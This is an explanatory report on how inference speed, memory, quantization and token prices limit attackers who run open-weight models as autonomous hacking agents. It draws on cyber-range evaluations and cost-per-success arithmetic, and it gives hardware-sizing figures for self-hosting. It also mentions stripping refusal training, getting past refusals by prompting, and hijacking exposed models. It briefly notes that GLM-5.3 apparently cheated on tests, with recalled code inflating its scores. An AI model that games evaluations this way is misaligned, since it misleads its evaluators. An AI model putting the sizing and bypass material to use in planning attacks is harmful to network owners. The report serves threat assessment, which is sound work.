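# Inference speed and hardware cost as limits on AI-run attacks with open-weight models

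## What it takes to run an attack agent on an open model

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Two examples from 2026 are GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and V4-Pro, from its competitor DeepSeek. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it only through an interface that the developer can shut off. Open-weight models worry security researchers because an attacker can connect one to ordinary software tools and let it move through a computer network on its own, and the developer can't stop it. Running such an agent for hours or days still takes memory, speed, money and access to hardware. These requirements reduce the number of possible attackers, by an amount that depends on a few technical quantities.

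De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most open-weight models come without the training data or code that the term "open source" requires, though people often call them that. This hardly matters to an attacker, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples).

### Why a developer cannot recall the weights

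The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts and take the model offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because downloaded copies keep working. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item on GLM-5.2, reports that Z.AI released that model in June 2026, one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it. Nobody can suspend GLM-5.2 in this way, because users can run their own copies.

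Safeguards are also a weak barrier. Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves. But in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, considers this training often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Attackers do not each have to do this themselves, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Casper and colleagues think defenses can at best make tampering more laborious.

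A developer can still delay the release of a model's weights. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the governance organization Concordia AI, gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Z.AI no longer controlled the model once the weights were public.

Once an open-weight model is released, the remaining obstacle for an attacker is running it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune that the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This claim can be checked against figures for hardware requirements and costs.

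### One turn of an agent

A language model only takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that lets the model use tools in a loop and feeds the results back to it. Models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

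*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, details of the machine and the user's task. The model processes this text and writes either a final message or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a command to list the files in a directory. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and submits the whole text again so that the model can use the output when it writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call.

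An agent can carry out an attack using the same loop it uses for programming, with a different task at the top of the prompt. An attack run is one attempt at a multi-step attack, from the first instruction until the agent succeeds or stops. Whoever launches the run usually sets a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the agent may read and write in total.

Because each prompt contains all the earlier ones, the model soon processes more tokens as input than it generates as output. If every turn adds *a* tokens, the prompt after *n* turns is *an* tokens long, but the harness has submitted *an*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens a turn, 100 turns add up to about 10 million tokens of input, of which only 200,000 are new. The prompt also can't exceed the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. When a run approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history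 with a shorter summary and continues.

### What the hardware does with a prompt

Inference, the work of running a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the hardware processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that prefill is usually limited by how fast the chips calculate, while decode is usually limited by how fast they can fetch the model's parameters and stored context from memory, which they must do at every step.

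The stored context is called the key-value (KV) cache. It holds intermediate results for text the model has already read, so the hardware doesn't have to compute them again. Each prompt in an agent's session begins with the whole previous prompt, so with the cache, only the newly added tokens need prefill. The rest are cached tokens, which the system serves from the KV cache at a small fraction of the cost of new input. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing these caches, puts the saving at up to about 90% per token.

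In the run of 100 turns above, 98% of the input could come from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* describes the same trend in real sessions, with the cached share of the input approaching 100% as turns accumulate. This requires enough memory to hold both the model and the cache, which grows with the context. The harness must also keep the earlier part of the prompt unchanged. Bolin explains that a cache hit requires the old prompt to match the start of the new one exactly, and describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, causing cache misses.

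Most large open-weight models have a design called mixture of experts. In place of one big network that handles every token, each layer has many smaller ones, the experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the bookkeeping in simplified form, for *N* experts of which the router selects *K*:

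P_total = P_always + *N* × P_expert

P_active = P_always + *K* × P_expert

Here P_always is the number of parameters that every token uses, P_expert is the number in one expert, and P_active is the number of active parameters, those used for any one token. If the router selects four of 128 experts, a token uses about 3% of the experts but a larger share of the whole model, because it also uses the P_always parameters.

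A mixture-of-experts design lets an attacker run a model faster but hardly reduces the memory it needs. The computation per token depends on the number of active parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) stresses that all the parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may use any expert.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the space for the weights to about a quarter, and the model often runs faster too, because decoding spends most of its time moving data. The weights lose some precision, and researchers disagree about how much ability the model loses as a result. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to differences in how researchers test. For threat assessment, it is safer not to assume that a full-precision model's score carries over to a heavily compressed copy on a personal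 computer.

### Money, time and access

Money is the simplest limit on an attack run. The cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, but new input, cached input and output usually have separate prices, so it can't be estimated well from the total token count alone. Output includes the reasoning tokens that many models write before they answer, which providers bill even when the user never sees them. Failed attempts also cost money, so what matters to an attacker is the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

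Somebody who runs the model on their own machine pays by the hour, so the price per token depends on how busy the machine is. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that the hardware generates for all users together, and interactivity is the number that one user or agent receives. If a hypothetical machine costs $20 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second across many users, a million tokens cost about $5.60. If a single agent has the machine to itself and receives 50 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $111. Providers get the lower figure by batching, which means processing many users' requests at once so that they share the work of fetching the parameters, though each user then receives tokens more slowly.

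Time is a separate limit because decode is sequential. A run's minimum duration is roughly the number of tokens the agent must write in sequence, divided by interactivity, plus the time taken by tools and prefill. Writing a million tokens in sequence takes about eight hours at 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will tolerate, and more than two days at five tokens per second. The delay matters if the target's administrators might patch the vulnerability or find and remove the intruder before the run finishes. An attacker preparing tools offline may have no deadline.

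Buying more machines speeds up only the parts of an attack that can run in parallel. It allows more agents to run at once, and SemiAnalysis describes harnesses that launch several short-lived subagents in a single turn. When each step needs the result of the last, only faster decoding or a model that generates fewer tokens will save time.

The remaining limit is access to either hardware that can hold the model or a provider that will not cut the attacker off. Even a well-funded attacker can fail if sellers refuse the order or a provider closes the account halfway through a run.

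### Self-hosting and hosted inference

Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that one owns or rents. The attacker can choose any version of the model, including one without safeguards, and no inference provider reads the prompts. But the attacker needs enough memory to run the model, must set up the serving software, and pays for the machine even while it sits idle waiting for a tool to finish. Memory and speed are likely to be the main obstacles. Renting makes it easier to get enough memory, but the attacker then depends on the hardware's owner, who can end the lease.

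With hosted inference, the attacker buys tokens from a provider that runs the model, which need not be the model's developer. freeCodeCamp's *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5* lists companies such as DeepInfra and Novita that sell access to Z.AI's GLM-5, and describes their customers as "just using a cheaper API" rather than self-hosting. The attacker needs almost no hardware and benefits from batching. However, hosting restores much of the control lost when the weights were released, because the provider can inspect traffic, limit its rate and ban the customer. Tse and colleagues therefore see identity checks and monitoring by such intermediaries as one of the main remaining safeguards. These are weaker than a closed developer's safeguards because a banned customer can use the same model through another provider.

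The buyer also has to accept whichever version of the model the provider runs, including its refusals. Careful prompting can sometimes get around the refusals. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily this works on GLM-5.2 (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

The argument that only well-resourced actors can use the largest models therefore applies at most to self-hosting. Someone who can't get the hardware may still be able to buy tokens from a hosting provider. Some attackers avoid both costs by hijacking models that other people have left exposed online (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

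### What the evidence covers

Nearly all measurements of AI agents as attackers concern cyberattacks. A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, so evaluators can run one from start to finish on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests, and count every token. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. An agent helping with a biological weapon, for example, would also depend on laboratory work, which token counts don't measure.

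AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so they can measure how many tokens an attack takes but not whether it would finish before someone noticed. SemiAnalysis built its agent benchmark of serving speed from 393 recorded sessions of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Attack runs use the same kind of loop, with a growing prompt, but a network scan may return far more text than a programmer's test suite, or keep the model waiting far longer, and either would change the cost of a turn.

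## How many tokens an attack takes and how far open models get

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens to keep testing affordable. An agent that fails at that limit might have succeeded with more tokens, and an attacker who can pay for them can let it continue. Estimating the cost of an attack therefore requires knowing how the chance of success changes with the token budget and how many tokens a long attack needs.

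### How success rises with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organization ran models on some of its private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The harness compressed the history as an attempt went on. Both older and newer models succeeded substantially more often with the larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. Models from November 2025 onward could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

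AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If *g* is the gain per doubling and *B*₀ is some starting budget, then

success at *B* = success at *B*₀ + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *g* is about 5.4 points per doubling. Doubling again to 100 million tokens would raise the rate to about 35%, but those last five points would use as many tokens as it took to reach 30%. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, if only because no success rate can exceed 100%.

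A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures how larger token budgets affect other kinds of work. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Hacking offers a lot of this feedback because the agent can see whether a login or a command on the target worked.

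### Longer tasks need more tokens

The same study relates the tokens an agent needs to the time a skilled human would need. It covers 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, and 211 software tasks from the research organization METR. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The result is roughly a power law:

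tokens = *a* × (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens if *b* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *b* is 0.7. The relation holds even for the runs that use the fewest tokens, so the token count seems to reflect the work the task requires and not only waste by the agent.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. These round figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. Even with *b* at 1, a 40-hour week takes 40 times the tokens of an hour, so it reaches a billion only if the hour took 25 million. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. The relation is good enough for estimating orders of magnitude, but not for estimating how many tokens a particular attack will take.

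The length of task a model appears able to handle also depends on its token budget. AISI measures this length with the 80% time horizon, the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the newest models in the study, the horizon on narrow cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the lower budget would therefore underestimate what the same model can do for anyone willing to pay for more tokens.

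These are all single technical problems with a definite answer. An intrusion into a company is a series of many such problems, and each step depends on the access gained in earlier ones.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known test of a multi-step attack is a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour the expert would need.

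*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. To get this improvement, the person running the agent only has to pay for the tokens and needs no special skill.

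The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole range. The last ten steps therefore make up more than half the work, so counting steps makes an unfinished run look closer to success than it is. On another range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

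Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, became the first to complete "The Last Ones", as AISI reported in April 2026.

### How far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro got

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight models with leading closed models. It used 70 narrow cyber tasks. Of these, 18 suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and 8 require an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

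The open models did worse on "The Last Ones", where AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. This matched the result of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag combines results from the narrow tasks and the ranges.

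AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The cause affects how long this limit will last, since a better harness might improve planning, but it would probably take a better model to supply missing skill. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so a determined user might get somewhat better results from them.

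Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that planning limits how far an open model gets in an attack. Irregular ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and found that the model had real technical depth on bounded problems, including reverse engineering and writing custom exploits. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own benchmark. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on that progress in the remaining stages. Opus 4.6 and two other closed models of similar general cyber ability did better at carrying attacks from start to finish.

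The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, where a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web scripts in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available capability markers, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself on rented data-center chips, with the weights quantized to eight bits. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that quantization had not seriously degraded the model. The test results should therefore also apply to an attacker who hosts the model at this mild level of compression.

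The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. V4-Pro is so cheap that the cost of tokens hardly limits anyone, but its attempts on the range ended early. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its bills may have differed from these estimates.

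### Newer open models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which soon overtook GLM-5.2. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the range within 100 million tokens in one of its ten runs. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished the range in six and seven runs out of ten. The gap was wider in exploit development, where the best closed models achieved full control of the program in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

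GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training, the later stages of training. An attacker with the hardware for GLM-5.2 could therefore expect to run the stronger model on it. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks, and Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling in exploit development, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

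GLM-5.3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The benchmark contained 13 scenarios when Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes runs in which the model moved from one compromised application to internal services and coordinated work across several machines. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks.

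The same evaluation gives a reason for caution about some of the other scores. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed, but that doesn't help it find flaws that were already there.

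GLM-5.3 trails closed models by more on long tasks than on short ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos model. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. CAISI estimated the lag at around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.2 had also nearly matched closed models on bounded problems and trailed them by more on long chains of steps.

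Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026, has narrowed the gap between open and closed models on long attack chains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security than earlier ones. On these, Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In December 2026, AISI described a range called Zero Energy as its hardest. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two closed models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

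### From the price of a run to the price of a success

Because failed runs also cost money, Irregular proposed cost per success as the measure of whether an attack is worth its price.

Suppose that each attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier attempts went. Let *N* be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, is then back at the start, so

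*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*

The expected cost of a success is therefore *C*/*p*. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs of "The Last Ones", a success rate of 10%. Assuming each run costs $46, the figure for GLM-5.2, a success costs $460 on average. An attacker who pays for ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Reaching 90% takes 22 attempts and about $1,000, and reaching 95% takes 29 attempts and about $1,300. A model that costs more per run can cost less per success. For example, one that cost $85 a run and succeeded seven times in ten would average $121 per success.

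Ten runs are too few to estimate *p* precisely. One success in ten is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, which puts the cost per success between roughly $100 and $18,000. Failure in all ten runs doesn't show that a model can't finish, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case out of 18. For threat assessment, a single range result supports a statement like "hundreds to thousands of dollars", and hardly anything more exact.

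Shorter tasks allow more attempts and better measurements. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, three times each, and cut off any attempt that exceeded a spending cap. They calculate cost per solve by dividing the bill for all three rounds by the number of challenges solved in an average round. (The bill must cover all three, because Claude Opus 4.8 cost $94.58 in total, and 39 attempts at the cap of $2.10 come to only $81.90.) Dividing by the number of successful attempts instead gives a third of their figures, and this is the number comparable with *C*/*p*:

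| Model | Weights | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Total spent | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $0.75 | 43.9% | $64.58 | $1.29 |

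V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, came close to GPT-5.5 by making more tool calls, an average of 145 per attempt against 21. The extra calls offset its lower token price. On short challenges, an attacker can apparently make up for a weaker model with more tool calls, at about the same price per success. There is less reason to expect this to work on long attacks, since GLM-5.2 solved 73.5% of the Cybench challenges but stalled a third of the way through the range "The Last Ones".

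Raising V4 Flash's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per run added about 12 successes for $18.45, or $1.54 each, more than four times the average cost per success under the lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues obtained the $0.80 row by replaying the $2.10 runs and counting as failures those that had spent more than $0.80. AISI expects cost per success to follow a U-shaped curve as the budget grows. It is high when the budget is so small that almost nothing succeeds, and high again when the budget is so large that much of the money goes to runs that made a fatal mistake long ago. AISI's and Irregular's measurements on difficult challenges had this shape.

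The price of a run is uncertain. V4-Pro cost about $0.57 per Cybench attempt. At the rate behind AISI's $1.19 estimate, $0.57 would buy almost 50 million tokens, far more than an average attempt could plausibly use in its 21 tool calls. Buyers evidently pay very different rates for the same model, largely because of how they handle cached tokens, and $1.19 is probably close to the minimum.

### When every attempt stalls at the same step

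The formulas above assume that attempts are independent, as if each were a fresh roll of the same dice. Attempts by the same model on the same network have a lot in common. If the attack has *n* steps and the model completes step *i* with probability *q*ᵢ once it gets there, then

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If the model can't do one of the steps, its chance of completing the attack is zero, however well it handles the others and however many times it tries. GLM-5.2's stall around step 11 may be a case of this. If so, dividing $46 by a small success probability would not give the cost of a success, because no amount of spending on that model would produce one.

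An attacker or analyst often knows only a model's average success rate over many targets, which can hide the fact that some targets are beyond the model. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts overall. If every target is equally hard, ten attempts on one target have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the model instead succeeds in half its attempts on one target in five and never on the rest, that chance is only 20%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

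The costs also differ. If the attacker makes up to ten attempts per target and stops after a success, the first version still takes ten attempts per success. The second takes about 42, because most of the attempts go to targets that will never be breached. At $46 a run, a success costs $460 in the first version and about $1,900 in the second. Someone who needs to get into one particular organization bears the full risk that it can't be breached, while a criminal who will take any victim can give up early and move on. An average success rate from a test suite is therefore a better guide to the criminal's prospects than to those of an attacker with a fixed target.

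Splitting a token budget into shorter attempts has the same problem. In AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, the short attempts use fewer tokens per success (40 million, against up to 167 million), but they succeed mostly on tasks short enough to finish within 2 million tokens. No model in AISI's tests completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would not have completed it, while one run of 100 million might have.

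Several things can keep repeated attempts from all failing in the same way. Models choose their words partly at random, so one run may find an approach that another missed. Kimi K3's single success, when its average run ended at step 17, suggests that this happens. A different harness or a second model may also have different weaknesses. Finding out whether a stall is permanent requires looking at where individual runs stop, which an average doesn't show.

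### What the ranges leave out

On a real network, a failed attempt may also make the next one less likely to succeed, because a defender might notice it, fix the vulnerability and lock the intruder out. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, defensive software or penalties for triggering alerts, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find. An agent there can scan noisily, guess wrong and start again, losing only tokens.

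A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the campaign. The attacker keeps trying until either a success or an alert comes first, and the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

In a range, *d* is zero, so an attacker with enough money always succeeds eventually if *p* is above zero. With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, the chance of ever succeeding is 36%. With *d* = 0.5, it is 18%, however large the attacker's budget is. A model with *p* = 0.7 would still succeed 82% of the time at *d* = 0.5. Detection therefore reduces the success of unreliable models most, and on long attacks open models have so far been among the unreliable ones.

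## Model size, memory and quantization

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on rented data-center chips, and AISI bought its tokens from hosting providers. An attacker who wants to run such a model privately needs a machine with enough fast memory to hold the weights, because the chips read them for every token they generate. If the weights don't fit, the software either fails to load the model or keeps part of it in slower storage, which can lengthen a run from hours to weeks.

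### Calculating the memory a model needs

The memory a model needs, in gigabytes (GB), is

memory = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + KV cache + overhead

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Overhead is the working space of the serving software. The model card *GLM-5* gives the size of Z.AI's GLM-5 as 744 billion parameters, so its weights alone take

744 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,488 GB at 16 bits

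744 × 8 ÷ 8 = 744 GB at 8 bits

744 × 4 ÷ 8 = 372 GB at 4 bits

A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The 16-bit version would need at least 19 of these chips and the 8-bit version at least ten. Only the 4-bit version fits in one server, leaving 268 GB for the KV cache and overhead. Small setups also need spare memory. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), a model with 70 GB of weights took up about 85 GB of memory.

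Published figures for GLM-5.3 conflict. *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026), a blog post by the cyber insurer Resilience, gives roughly 743 billion parameters and says the 16-bit version, at 1.5 terabytes, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, less than half the size of that version. The official repository, *GLM-5.3*, contains 753.3 billion parameters, nearly all at 8 bits, in about 756 GB of files. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, a reference page that covers both models, lists 744 billion as Z.AI's headline figure for the family and 753 billion as the total in the files. The difference is about the size of one extra layer, which drafts upcoming tokens to speed up generation.

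Automatic parameter counts can also be misleading. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, shows 386 billion parameters for a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3, apparently because it counts each pair of packed 4-bit numbers as one. File size is a more reliable guide to the hardware a model needs.

### Which models fit on which machines

The table matches typical hardware to open models, counting only the weights.

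| Hardware | Memory | Example of a model that fits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card or ordinary laptop | 8–32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | 16–17 GB |
| Workstation card | 96 GB | Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB |
| Unified-memory desktop | 128 GB | a 200-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 100 GB |
| Two linked desktops | 256 GB | GLM-5.3-Flash at 4 bits | 160 GB |
| Server with eight 80 GB chips | 640 GB | GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | about 390 GB |
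| Server with eight 141 GB chips | 1,128 GB | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | 756 GB |
| Rack with 72 chips | over 13,000 GB | Kimi K3 at 4 bits | at least 1,400 GB |

Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a dense model, so every token uses all 27 billion parameters. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8* lists a 16.1 GB file and a minimum of 16 GB of memory, but a 16 GB machine would have no room left for the cache. A machine with 24 or 32 GB is more realistic for an agent.

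In a unified-memory desktop, the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. Netlas' *Desktop AI Supercomputers and Automated Cyberattacks* (2026) describes one such desktop, Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small machine with 128 GB that can run models of up to 200 billion parameters, or 405 billion if the owner links two. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, needs two linked machines because it has 320 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

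The full GLM-5.3 needs a data-center server, and if the model barely fits in the server's memory, the agent has to work with a shorter context. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*, the 4-bit copy with the misleading count, can use the model's full context of a million tokens on eight H200 chips with 141 GB each. On eight H100s, PhalaCloud recommends a shorter context and a setting that gives the weights and cache 78% of the memory, or about 500 GB. The weights take up most of that, leaving roughly 110 GB for the cache.

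Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It doesn't fit in either type of server in the table, but eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB chips would hold the weights, so it doesn't strictly need a rack.

### Moving a large model to slower memory

A mixture-of-experts model has to be in memory as a whole, but it reads only its active parameters for each token. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters. At 4 bits, it reads about 21 GB per generated token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), while the whole model takes up 372 GB. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B reads its entire 16–17 GB file for every token. GLM-5 therefore needs only about a quarter more bandwidth (the rate at which data moves from memory to the chip) to run at the same speed, although it has almost 28 times as many parameters.

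The time spent reading weights sets an upper limit on speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ GB read per token

Eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64,000 GB from memory per second, which limits GLM-5 at 4 bits to about 3,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis notes that real systems are far slower because of other delays. But the limit is high enough that an attacker might be able to keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slower and cheaper. At 500 GB per second, a plausible speed for a server's memory, the limit is 24 tokens per second.

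Splitting the model between a graphics card and ordinary memory raises this limit. The card can hold the parameters that every token uses, while ordinary memory holds the experts. Based on the architecture SemiAnalysis lists for GLM-5.2, the eight experts selected in each of 75 layers total about 23 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that is 11 GB per token, which raises the limit to about 44 tokens per second.

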